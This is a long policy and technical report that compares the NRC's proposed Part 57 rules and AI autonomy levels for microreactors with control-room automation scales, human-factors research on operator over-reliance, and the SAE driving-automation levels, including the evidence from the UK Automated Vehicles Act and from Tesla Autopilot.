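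Part 57 would classify plants by whether they need operators to limit radiation exposure in an accident. A plant would be "operator-independent" if its design keeps the dose to a person outside its restricted area within 1 rem without any operator action, and "operator-dependent" if it needs an operator's help to stay within that limit. One rem is somewhat more than the average American receives from all sources in a year.

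At an operator-dependent plant, the NRC would license each operator individually, after a medical examination and an agency-approved test. An operator-independent plant could use generally licensed operators, who wouldn't need a medical examination. The company would train them and test them itself, using NRC-approved examination methods, and send the agency a list of their names once a year.

Under a sharp cutoff like this, two plants with almost the same risk can have very different operator licensing. For example, the worst accident without operator action might cause a dose of 0.9 rem at one plant and 1.1 rem at the other. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* warns that the proposal could create "a new set of boundary problems", and lists the assumptions behind remote and autonomous operation among the factors that will determine whether it does.

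An "operator-independent" plant would still have operators. Each plant would need an NRC-approved staffing plan, backed by an analysis of the staff's tasks. The operators would need displays that let them judge the plant's condition and a way to shut down the reactor immediately. But they could work from a remote control station, and the agency clearly expects some sites to have no staff. Plants that use more highly enriched fuel and have no staff on site would have to check their fuel inventory every six months instead of every twelve.

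The proposal would also allow load following if the owner has measures to stop the demand for electricity from endangering the reactor. These could be automatic controls, automatic protection, or a qualified person who watches continuously and can step in immediately. In the example above, the protection system that shuts down the reactor at 110 percent might be enough without a person watching.

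These staffing and load-following provisions do not depend on whether the controller was trained on data. The NRC's summary, *Proposed Part 57*, says applicants could include features for "off site or autonomous operation", and it seems to use "autonomous" to mean running without people. If so, the unattended PID controller would be autonomous under Part 57 but not under the 2023 plan, because it was not trained on data.

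The review a change receives may not match its effect on autonomy. Under Part 57, an owner would need a license amendment to remove one person from the staffing plan, even if the plant's NRC level stayed the same. Replacing a PID controller with a trained model moves the plant from NRC Level 0 to Level 3 or 4, but the owner would go through the checks in 10 CFR 50.59 and might not need an amendment.

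The agency hasn't fully made up its mind about remote and autonomous operation. It called this a "paradigm shift" and asked the public whether to allow it at plants where an accident would have low consequences, and what extra requirements or guidance reviewers would need. According to *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57*, a briefing by NRC staff members Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy (2026), applicants would have to cover autonomous operation in their safety analysis.

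### One operator for many reactors

Power Magazine reported that Part 57 could let a single licensed operator oversee a fleet of reactors. Table 1 doesn't account for the number of reactors each person supervises, so a trained controller is at NRC Level 3 even if its supervisor is watching fifty reactors instead of one.

If each reactor needs a person's attention 1 percent of the time, and problems occur independently, an operator with ten reactors would face two or more problems at once about 0.4 percent of the time, or 37 hours a year. With fifty reactors, it would be about 9 percent of the time, or 780 hours. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a storm could affect a whole region and a bad software update could affect every reactor that received it, so the operator would be busiest when the trained model was least reliable.

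It may also be worth keeping someone available even when the safety analysis doesn't require it. The NRC wants generally licensed operators to have the authority to depart from a plant's license conditions in an emergency, as senior operators do today, because the agency "cannot predict every possible scenario". An operator already dealing with three other reactors may not be much help in an unforeseen emergency, and at NRC Level 4 there might be nobody to use that authority.

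### How passive safety limits a controller's mistakes

The NRC can consider these arrangements because many microreactors rely on passive safety, meaning physical effects that work without pumps, power or people. Part 57 would require several such features. For example, a rise in power would have to reduce reactivity, which would counteract the rise. The reactor would also need a highly reliable passive way to remove decay heat, which the fuel keeps producing after the chain reaction stops.

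Suppose turning the drums outward by one degree adds as much reactivity as a 1 percent rise in power removes. If a controller wrongly turns the drums outward by five degrees, the power rises until the two effects balance, at about 5 percent too high. A person might not notice until the next morning, and the fuel would probably be fine. If the controller turns them by 60 degrees, the same arithmetic gives a 60 percent rise, though a real reactor wouldn't behave so simply over such a large range. The fuel may not tolerate that, so Part 57 would also require devices that can stop the reactor quickly. Passive cooling would then carry away the decay heat.

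The same feedback can also cause problems. A reactor that loses reactivity as it heats up generally gains it as it cools down, so a controller that sends too much coolant through the core can raise the power without moving the drums. Passive cooling can fail too. If it relies on air moving through a duct, leaves or snow could block the duct, and at an empty site nobody would be there to see it.

The dose limit also leaves out many harms to customers and owners. A trained controller that shut down the reactor ten times in one winter would leave the town it supplied without heat but still easily pass the 1 rem test. One that changed the power too often might wear out the drum motors years early. Workers inside the plant have separate radiation limits because the 1 rem test applies to people outside it.

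How much the NRC needs to know about a controller depends on what the safety analysis assumes. Dickson and colleagues explain that an applicant could meet the 1 rem limit by analyzing a maximum hypothetical accident, or worst case. If that case includes the most harmful drum movement the motors can physically make, the public's safety doesn't depend on how well the controller works, and reviewers could spend little time on how it learned. If the analysis instead assumes that the controller will never turn the drums more than ten degrees at once, reviewers need evidence for that assumption, even if an operator is watching.

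## The NRC's control-room automation scale and the experiments behind it

An operator who watches a machine is a safeguard only if the operator notices its mistakes and can deal with them. The NRC's specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, were looking at this problem long before the agency wrote its AI levels. They have their own scale of automation, and researchers disagree about whether higher levels of automation make operators worse at supervising. The disagreement matters for AI because NRC Level 2 relies on a person to vet an algorithm's advice, and Level 3 on a person to supervise its actions.

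### Five levels for the control room

*Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700, Revision 3; O'Hara and Fleger, 2020) gives NRC reviewers guidelines for the alarms, displays, controls and automated systems that operators use to run a plant. The guidelines on automation draw on a 2010 report by John O'Hara and James Higgins of Brookhaven National Laboratory. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020) sets out the five levels of automation from that work. The table below paraphrases them, with invented examples about keeping water in a tank.

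| Level | What the automation does | What the operators do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual operation | Nothing | Everything | An operator reads the gauge and opens the valve. |
| Shared operation | Some of the tasks | The other tasks | Software works out how much water to add, and an operator adds it. |
| Operation by consent | Acts when operators direct it to | Watch closely, approve actions and intervene if necessary | Software opens the valve after an operator presses "approve". |
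| Operation by exception | Runs by itself except in particular situations | Approve critical decisions, and may intervene | Software keeps the tank full but asks before using the emergency supply. |
| Autonomous operation | Runs by itself, and operators can't normally disable it | Monitor it, and act as a backup where they can | Software refills the tank whenever the water falls below a limit. |

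These levels cover all automation, including systems that follow fixed rules. An automatic reactor protection system fits autonomous operation, the top level of this scale, but is at NRC Level 0 if it contains no AI. "Autonomous" also implies less independence from operators here than in the 2023 plan. Operators still monitor a system in autonomous operation, so if a trained model ran it, the system would be at NRC Level 3, not Level 4.

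The valve software described earlier, which waits for an operator to press "approve", doesn't quite fit NRC Level 2 or Level 3, but it is a clear case of operation by consent.

Reviewers also use control-room levels of automation. *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation* (Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes, 2020) quotes a criterion from NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide to reviewing an applicant's design process. Applicants should assign each function to a level of automation and "identify the technical bases" for their choice. For example, they might automate one action because it has to happen within two seconds and leave another to people because it needs judgment. An applicant therefore has to justify a low level as well as a high one. The 2023 plan has nothing comparable for the AI levels.

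### From one scale to four ratings

Most scales of this kind go back to Sheridan and Verplank, who published ten levels in 1978 in a report on controlling undersea robots. At the lowest level, a person decides and acts without help. At successively higher levels, the computer offers options, recommends one, and carries it out if the person approves. Higher still, it acts unless the person vetoes the action, and at the top it decides and acts alone.

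The NRC's scale is based only indirectly on this one. In *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010) considered several schemes, including later work by Sheridan. They modified one that Billings had developed for aircraft, because it seemed to best suit the variety of automation in nuclear plants.

The meaning of "exception" has shifted. In the NRC's version of operation by exception, operators must approve critical decisions. *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors* (Choi and Kim, 2026) uses the term for a system that announces an action and performs it unless an operator rejects it within a set time. If the operator is busy and doesn't respond, a critical action goes ahead under Choi and Kim's definition but not under the NRC's.

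Choi and Kim describe a more basic limitation of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A single line from manual to automatic can't represent a system that analyzes information by itself but leaves every action to people. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with this by dividing the work into four functions (acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding what to do and doing it) and giving a system a separate level for each.

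The NRC's human-factors work partly adopted this idea. O'Hara and colleagues treat the function being automated and the level of automation as separate dimensions, alongside four others, including the automation's reliability. A 2000 NRC study of computerized procedures had already gone further by listing 15 functions, each of which could be manual, advisory, shared or automatic. The 2023 plan returned to a one-dimensional scale in Table 1.

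### An alarm system rated both ways

A disturbance at a nuclear plant can set off more alarms than operators can read. Software can help by removing false and redundant alarms and working out what has gone wrong. Idaho National Laboratory developed a support system that detects abnormal conditions, diagnoses faults, predicts what the plant will do next and recommends a response.

Imagine a similar system that uses a trained model. A cooling pump slows down, and 60 alarms go off within two minutes. The software hides 50 of them as duplicates or side effects, diagnoses a blocked filter, and recommends switching to the spare pump. An operator looks at the remaining ten alarms, agrees, and makes the switch by hand.

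At a second plant, operators see all 60 alarms and diagnose the fault themselves. They decide to switch pumps and tell the software to do it, and the software moves the valves in the right order. The table below rates both systems.

| | Alarm-diagnosis system | Pump-switching system |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: software chooses which alarms to show | Low: operators see every alarm |
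| Analyzing information | High: software diagnoses the fault | None |
| Deciding | Medium: software recommends, and the operator decides | None |
| Acting | None | High: software moves the valves |
| Level on the control-room scale | Shared operation | Operation by consent |

The single level is higher for the pump-switching system, although its operators probably understand the fault better. The alarm-diagnosis system is at NRC Level 2 on the AI scale because a person vets its recommendation, but that person relies on evidence the software selected. If a leak is really slowing the pump, and the one alarm that would reveal the leak is among the 50 hidden ones, a careful operator could still approve the wrong response. A reviewer could see this risk from the high ratings in the first two rows, but not from "NRC Level 2", and might then ask whether operators can see the hidden alarms.

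Four ratings are harder to use, though, because they don't show which system needs more attention when one is higher on analysis and the other on action.

Rating the automation level of real work can also be arbitrary. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) revisits a 1998 experiment in which two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six simulated plant scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classifications from records of what the automatic equipment and the operators had done, using formulas based on the number of actions, the time spent on them, or both. They found that almost any classification was possible, depending on the formula.

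For example, suppose the automation makes 40 adjustments lasting five seconds each, and operators perform ten tasks lasting a minute each. The automation performs 80% of the actions, but operators account for 75% of the total working time.

### How people come to rely on automation too much

O'Hara and Higgins describe over-reliance as a mismatch between trust and reliability. Operators who trust an unreliable system keep using it when they should stop, which researchers call misuse, while those who distrust a reliable system lose its benefits, which is called disuse. Well-calibrated trust means knowing when the system is likely to be right.

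Over-reliance leads to two kinds of error. An operator may fail to act because the automation didn't raise an alarm (an error of omission), or may follow wrong advice (an error of commission). Suppose an aid makes 50 recommendations a year, 98 percent are right, and five crews share the work equally. The aid then makes one wrong recommendation a year, and each crew sees one about every five years. Checking almost never finds a mistake, so crews have little reason to keep checking thoroughly and get little practice at spotting mistakes.

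Taking over from automation is a separate problem. The operator may not know what the plant has been doing and may be out of practice. O'Hara and Higgins give the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its airspeed sensors failed and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly manually at high altitude and never understood what had happened. In the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, the pilots wrongly thought the automation was controlling the airspeed and were not controlling it themselves.

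Nuclear plants have had handover problems too. At Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, operators did not finish switching the control rods from automatic to manual control, and the reactor's power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds.

Cases like these show that over-reliance and bad handovers happen, but not whether more automation makes them more likely. Testing that requires experiments, because accident investigators rarely examine the flights or shifts on which automation prevented a mistake.

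### Eighteen experiments, mostly with students

Many human-factors researchers expect a trade-off they call the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation should improve performance while the automation works but worsen it when the automation fails. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, summarizes it and defends its conclusions.

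The experiments compared at least two degrees of automation on tasks such as finding faults, keeping a changing system within limits, or making decisions with a computer's help. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by how well people did, then compared the two rankings using a statistic called Kendall's tau. If there are no ties,

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

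Low, medium and high automation make three pairs to compare. If people score higher with more automation in two pairs and lower in the third, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. A tau of 1 means more automation always went with a higher score, and −1 means it always went with a lower one.

| Measure | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
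| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means knowing what the system is doing and where it is heading. All four averages fit the lumberjack effect, though the results for workload and awareness were only borderline statistically significant.

The pattern was much stronger in six experiments where the automation went from helping people understand a situation to helping them choose or carry out an action. Tau was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. This suggests people stay better prepared if they still have to work out the response themselves. But only two of the six experiments seem to have measured manual performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is only weak evidence.

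The averages also don't show how much worse people did. Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked conditions by whether the differences were statistically significant. A two-second delay could count as much as a two-minute one. The participants in all but four of the experiments were students, who had much less training than a reactor operator. O'Hara and colleagues gave the same warning in 2010 about the studies behind the NRC's guidance.

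### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning tested the lumberjack effect using data from a 2002 experiment with licensed reactor crews at Norway's Halden research project. The crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which imitates a whole plant. They worked either manually or with one of three degrees of help from a computerized procedure system. At one point, a valve in the simulated plant's pressure relief system failed to close.

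Awareness rose as automation increased, although the lumberjack effect predicts that it should fall. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled the failure.

They describe the rise in awareness as a large effect, with a partial eta-squared of 0.30. This statistic is roughly the share of the variation that goes with automation, after setting aside variation from other known factors. But the 0.30 is for a steady upward trend across the four conditions. The overall comparison gave F(3, 63) = 2.68, and one can work out its effect size from those numbers:

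(3 × 2.68) / (3 × 2.68 + 63) ≈ 0.11.

The p-value was 0.05, right at the usual cutoff. So the experiment is decent evidence against a large loss of awareness, on the measure used, but weaker evidence that automation improves awareness.

The operators' own ratings of problems with being "out of the loop", however, did fit the lumberjack effect, with an effect size of 0.20. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings less weight because they found no matching decline in performance.

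Two other simulator studies also failed to find the expected harm, though both have serious limits. In an earlier experiment on automated procedures, at the French utility EDF, automation made routine work more efficient (F(2, 10) = 6.80) but had no effect on workload, awareness or performance during failures. The participants were mostly engineers, worked alone instead of in crews, and didn't have to use the procedure system. (A later table in the same slides lists them as licensed operators.)

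In a 2009 study at Halden, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, with operators helping when systems failed. Researchers identified 17 probable cases of operators being out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning examined these cases and concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. But the experiment also varied staffing, displays and the difficulty of the scenarios, so it did not isolate the effect of automation.

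Some results from nuclear studies also conflict. In a Chinese experiment on automated emergency procedures, a high level of automation reduced workload and maintained good performance, but also reduced awareness.

### Why the two sides disagree

The most important difference is that the procedure system kept working in the Halden experiment, where the failure was a valve in the plant that stuck open. The lumberjack effect, as Wickens and colleagues point out, requires the automation itself to fail. A working aid might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, and more automation might help more. The danger arises when the aid shows the valve as closed while it is still open.

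They also object to how Jamieson and Skraaning measured awareness. In the test, operators judged how important various plant measurements were at a given moment, but an experienced operator could know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. This is a good objection, although knowing what to look at is surely part of awareness.

Their other objections concern the design. The experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it could test only part of the trade-off. Each ordering of the conditions had eight crews, which may be too few to detect a moderate effect. For example, if more automation raised the chance of a crew mishandling a failure from 10 to 30 percent, eight crews would be expected to mishandle about one failure at the lower level of automation and two at the higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

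In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis had participants who weren't students. Two of these used military personnel on tasks that matched their expertise only partly or not at all. The other two tested airline pilots and air traffic controllers. Only the experiment with controllers measured manual performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect. The meta-analysis therefore contains hardly any evidence that experts do worse when highly automated systems fail.

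There are reasons to expect experts to do better. Reactor operators practice for equipment failures, work in crews and have more than one source of information. None of the 18 experiments exposed people to automation failures as part of their training, though earlier research had found that such training affects how people use automation. But airline pilots are experts too, and the crashes of Flights 447 and 214 suggest that expertise isn't always enough.

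The Halden experiment probably doesn't refute the lumberjack effect, as Wickens and colleagues argue, but Jamieson and Skraaning are right that the laboratory results don't establish it for control rooms. The research doesn't justify a confident prediction about whether a licensed crew would show the effect when its automation fails.

More recently, the NRC ran three large experiments on control-room tasks with novices, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. If novices are good stand-ins for operators on some tasks, researchers could run much larger experiments. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) compared the same participants' workload at two levels of automation during a simulated emergency. Workload is hard to interpret by itself, because an operator may feel less busy either because the automation is working well or because the operator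 has stopped checking it.

Advice from a trained model may also be harder to check than the automation in the Halden experiment. Crews there could compare the system's steps with written procedures. A model that diagnoses a leak from patterns in 200 sensors might not follow a written procedure, and an operator might have no quick way to tell whether the diagnosis is right.

### What a supervisor can be expected to do

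Neither group of experiments is a good test of whether operators catch bad advice, which is the important question for NRC Level 2. The Halden crews had a working aid, and the breakdown results in the meta-analysis come from people whose automation had stopped working altogether. Wrong advice is harder to notice than a stopped system because it can look exactly like right advice.

An applicant could test this directly by giving crews wrong advice in a simulator. To show with 95 percent confidence that crews miss fewer than one in 20 wrong recommendations, the applicant would need 59 independent tests even if the crews caught every error, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. With eight crews, each would have to receive bad advice seven or eight times. After the first time they would be on their guard, so the later tests would be less informative about how they perform on an ordinary night shift.

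The tentative evidence about choosing actions also suggests dividing NRC Level 2. A model that only diagnoses a fault leaves the operator to work out the response, while one that recommends a response gives the operator something to approve. Both are at Level 2 when a person vets the output. If the laboratory results carry over to control rooms, the model that recommends a response needs more evidence that the vetting works. A designer could reduce the difference by having operators record their own diagnosis before they see the model's, though this would take time that they may not have in an emergency.

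At NRC Level 3, the operator has to notice that an algorithm is acting wrongly and then take over. This is closer to what the laboratory experiments tested, so the evidence for concern is somewhat stronger, although most of it comes from student participants. An applicant would need to show that operators still practice the task manually and have enough time to understand the plant before they act.

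Better displays may not be enough. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that showing operators what the automation was doing helped when it controlled individual components. The benefit did not reappear when the automation took over the steps of a procedure, which is more like what an AI system would do at NRC Level 3.

Another approach is adaptive automation, which adjusts how much the machine does as conditions change. It might return some tasks to an operator during a quiet shift, to maintain the operator's skills and attention, and take them back when the workload rises. O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive automation generally improved performance and operators' understanding of the automation, and the limited research on failures was also encouraging. But the handovers can cause confusion, and Higgins and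 colleagues found that the NRC's guidance was insufficient for reviewing what triggers them.

Choi and Kim suggest varying the level of automation by type of procedure. They favor more automation during routine monitoring, because long periods of it wear down attention, and less in emergencies, where operators need to keep their authority and understanding. Small reactors with passive safety may allow this because operators have longer to respond. If a procedure system used AI, it could be at NRC Level 3 during a normal startup and Level 2 during an accident. A reviewer would then have to examine both levels and the switch between them, which might come when the crew was busiest.

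## The SAE levels of driving automation

Car makers and control-room designers face a similar problem, because software does more and more of the work but a person may still have to take over at short notice. SAE International, an engineering association that writes standards for the vehicle industry, has published levels of driving automation since 2014 in its document J3016. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, dates from September 2026.

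J3016 began as a shared vocabulary for engineers and later placed more emphasis on the human's role, according to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024). Its six levels resemble the NRC's five in that both scales start at 0 and end with a machine that operates without a human, but the same number usually means something different on each scale. SAE's levels also depend on who handles a failure and under what conditions the system can work, neither of which appears in the NRC's table.

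### How a driving feature gets its level

SAE International calls moment-to-moment driving the "dynamic driving task". The previous edition of its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines this task as steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning maneuvers and signaling to others. The task doesn't include choosing a destination or a departure time.

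Anyone who knows how a feature is meant to work can find its level by asking four questions in order:

1. Does it continuously steer or control speed? If it does neither, it is at SAE Level 0. If it does only one, it is at SAE Level 1.
2. If it does both, does it also watch the road and respond to everything a driver would? If not, it is at SAE Level 2.
3. If so, can it always reach a safe stop by itself when something fails or conditions become unsuitable? If not, it is at SAE Level 3.
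4. If so, does it work only under certain conditions? If it does, it is at SAE Level 4. Otherwise it is at SAE Level 5.

| SAE level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and responds | Fallback | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
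| 3 | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The operating domain ("operational design domain") is the set of conditions that engineers designed the feature for. In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Fallback is the response when a failure stops the system from driving reliably or the vehicle leaves its operating domain. It may end in a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state such as being parked on the shoulder with hazard lights flashing.

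Suppose a radar sensor fails on a highway. With an SAE Level 2 feature, the driver should already be watching the road and has to deal with the problem immediately. An SAE Level 3 feature alerts the person in the driver's seat to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. An SAE Level 4 feature stops safely if nobody takes over, so that person can sleep.

People using an SAE Level 3 feature don't have to watch the road, but they must notice a request to take over or an obvious fault such as a burst tire. SAE International compares this to noticing a fire alarm, which people can do without monitoring the alarm. The comparison slightly understates the task, because the user also has to take control of a moving car.

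An SAE level applies to a feature, not a whole vehicle. One car might have both SAE Level 1 adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car in front, and an SAE Level 4 parking feature. Ordinary cruise control is SAE Level 0 because it holds a set speed without responding to traffic. Automatic emergency braking is also SAE Level 0 because it acts only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's job.

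The 2026 edition has new short descriptions of the levels. The old name for SAE Level 2, "partial driving automation", didn't indicate that the driver must supervise continually, but the new description does. SAE warns that the short descriptions still aren't the definitions.

### Matching the two scales row by row

The table below matches each NRC level with the SAE levels closest to it. The matches are an interpretation.

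| NRC level | Closest SAE levels | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| NRC Level 0: AI not used | Any, from 0 to 5 | SAE's levels don't depend on whether a system uses AI |
| NRC Level 1: Insight | 0 or none | Advice and planning aren't driving automation |
| NRC Level 2: Collaboration | 0 or none | A human still does all the driving |
| NRC Level 3: Operation | 1, 2 or 3 | SAE separates constant supervision from takeover on request |
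| NRC Level 4: Fully autonomous | 4 or 5 | SAE separates a limited domain from an unlimited one |

The mismatch is greatest at NRC Level 0. SAE notes that driverless airport shuttles have run on enclosed courses at SAE Level 4 for decades. Shuttles that old presumably follow fixed rules, so they would be at NRC Level 0, like the unattended microreactor with a conventional controller. SAE avoids the word "autonomous", partly because people use it inconsistently and partly because even the most advanced driving system obeys its users' commands. The NRC uses the word, but only for systems trained on data.

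A model at NRC Level 2 that recommends switching to a spare pump is like a lane departure warning in a car. A car with only that warning is at SAE Level 0, however much depends on the warning, because the driver still does all the driving. This rule makes sense for a scale that measures who drives, but it would be a poor guide to the risks of AI in a nuclear plant, where advice about an aging reactor vessel could mislead engineers for years. Many planning tools would have no SAE level, because the scale leaves out decisions such as where and when to travel. The tools that plants already use to sort problem reports and search documents are even less like driving.

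NRC Level 3 covers several kinds of supervision. A feature is at SAE Level 1 if a trained model controls a car's speed while a person steers, and at SAE Level 2 if the model does both while the person watches constantly. At SAE Level 3, the model drives alone until it alerts a person to take over. This level is harder to place on the NRC's scale because nobody oversees the system during normal driving, but the system still relies on a person to intervene, so NRC Level 4 doesn't fit either. NRC Level 3 is the closer match, but it then includes both an operator who watches the displays constantly and one who does paperwork until an alarm sounds.

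These are different jobs, and the second is safe only if the alarm comes early enough for the operator to catch up.

The distinction between SAE Levels 4 and 5 probably matters less for reactors. A car at SAE Level 5 can drive anywhere in its region that a typically skilled person could. The reactor equivalent would be a controller that could handle everything a trained crew could, including severe accidents, and no developer seems to be proposing one. Any realistic controller at NRC Level 4 would have a limited operating domain, so a reviewer would mainly need to know those limits.

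SAE also distinguishes between a remote person who helps a vehicle and one who must take over when it fails. In one example, an SAE Level 4 vehicle stops because of an object in its lane. A person elsewhere looks through its cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the vehicle to continue. The feature stays at SAE Level 4 because the vehicle does the driving and can remain safely stopped without help. If it relied on the remote person to take over after a failure, it would be at SAE Level 3. For a microreactor with an operator 300 miles away, the equivalent test is whether the reactor stays safe if the operator doesn't respond.

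### What would it mean for a reactor to pull over?

A trained controller for a microreactor might have this invented operating domain:

- reactor power between 30 and 100 percent;
- fuel less than five years old;
- at least three of four power sensors working;
- outdoor air below 40°C, so that passive cooling works as planned;
- a working connection to the remote operator.

Starting up the reactor would be outside this domain, so a person or a fixed program would have to do it. If a second sensor failed during normal operation, the controller would have to hand control to an operator or start a safe shutdown.

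Nuclear plants' technical specifications already set similar limits, but those limits apply to the plant, and a trained model may need narrower ones. For example, a plant might be safe with ten-year-old fuel even though the developers trained the model only on data from newer fuel.

Systems at SAE Level 3 and above have to detect when they are leaving their domain. A thermometer can show that the air is too hot, but an unfamiliar combination of ordinary readings is much harder for a model to detect. An applicant would have to show that the controller can detect when it should not be in charge.

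For a reactor, a minimal risk condition would mean that the chain reaction has stopped, something is removing the decay heat, and the radioactive material is contained. Unlike a parked car, which needs little more attention, a reactor in this state stays safe only if its cooling keeps working. A reactor that was producing 15 megawatts of heat may still produce about 0.9 megawatts just after shutdown and roughly 65 kilowatts a day later.

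SAE's definition of fallback also fits reactors badly. An SAE Level 4 driving system has to perform its own fallback. If a separate part of the vehicle stops the car after the driving system fails, SAE calls this a "failure mitigation strategy", and it doesn't raise a Level 3 feature to Level 4. Nuclear engineers have good reason to prefer separate equipment, because a fault in the controller is then less likely to disable the protection too. A trained controller that can't shut down the reactor itself, but has an excellent independent protection system behind it, wouldn't meet SAE's definition of Level 4, and the NRC shouldn't count that against it.

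### Levels that describe but don't prescribe

SAE calls its levels "descriptive and informative, rather than normative". They impose no requirements, and a feature that doesn't meet the definition of Level 4 isn't unsafe or noncompliant for that reason. Rules for manufacturers come from elsewhere. In June 2026, for example, China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported the formal approval of the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems.

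A higher SAE level doesn't imply that a feature is better or more sophisticated. In SAE's view, running a shuttle at Level 4 on an enclosed course is technologically easier than running a car at Level 3 on open roads in bad weather. The NRC, in contrast, treats its levels as a ranking when it suggests that higher ones may need greater scrutiny. The shuttle is a counterexample, because a system with no supervisor can be easier to review than one with a supervisor if its domain is simple.

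Manufacturers assign the SAE levels themselves, based on what they designed a feature to do. SAE says no set of tests can conclusively verify a level. The truck developer PlusAI, for example, describes its planned trucks as Level 4, although it doesn't expect to deploy them commercially until 2027. It tracks its progress separately and put its "safety case readiness" at 93.4 percent, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*.

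The human's role also depends on the feature's design rather than the person's behavior. If someone using an SAE Level 3 feature falls asleep in the driver's seat, SAE still classes that person as the "fallback-ready user". This keeps the vocabulary stable, because a car's level doesn't change with its driver's behavior, but a regulator still needs to know how often people fall asleep.

### Why Britain uses a different test

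Courts and regulators need to know who is responsible when a car hits someone, and the manufacturer's intentions don't settle that. In their joint report on automated vehicles, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, therefore wanted a regulator to verify that a feature was good enough for the law to stop treating its user as the driver. They didn't tie this legal test to an SAE level, partly because they had found that people interpreted the levels differently, including people who worked in the field.

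Parliament enacted a test of this kind in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. To satisfy it, a vehicle must have a feature designed to let it travel "autonomously", and it must be able to do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and that nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules. The government must write its safety principles with the aim of making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

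The result can vary with location and circumstances, so a car could pass on motorways and fail in city centers. The commissions wanted the regulator to endorse each feature's operating domain and to specify whether someone had to be in the driving seat.

The commissions considered SAE Level 3 the most difficult level. At that level, SAE expects the user to notice a burst tire even if the car doesn't ask for help. Under the commissions' proposal, a car could rely on its user to respond only to a clear and timely request, so a Level 3 feature that needed the user to feel the tire burst would fail their test. The standard had to be high because, if a feature passed, the person in the driving seat couldn't be prosecuted for how the car drove itself.

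In September 2026, Uber and the British company Wayve launched the UK's first autonomous rides, in London, using electric Fords with drivers still on board (Lewis, 2026, *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*). The cars have private hire licenses, which require a human driver. A permit route for driverless services opened in May, but the companies didn't use it (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*).

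If the driver watches the road and is ready to intervene, the car isn't traveling "autonomously" under the act. Its driving feature could still be SAE Level 4 if Wayve designed it to work without a driver, because a test driver doesn't lower a feature's SAE level. A comparable trained system in a nuclear plant would be at NRC Level 3 because a human is supervising it. In judging whether the car is safe today, what the driver is doing probably matters more than what Wayve eventually wants to build.

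City officials also have concerns that the SAE levels don't cover. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) lists congestion, accessibility and dealing with emergency services, along with road danger, among the criteria for agreeing to driverless passenger services.

### What has happened on the road

The best-known evidence about SAE Level 2 comes from an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, closed the investigation in April 2024. It reviewed 956 crashes and excluded about half for reasons such as insufficient data or other causes. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less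 hard. In 59 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, long enough to travel about 500 feet at 70 miles per hour. At least 13 fatal crashes apparently involved foreseeable misuse by the driver.

NHTSA's plain-language guide, *Levels of Automation*, sums up the driver's role at SAE Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor". The Tesla investigation is strong evidence that some drivers don't monitor. It doesn't show how often supervision fails, because the crash counts don't include the miles people drove safely or the crashes that Autopilot prevented.

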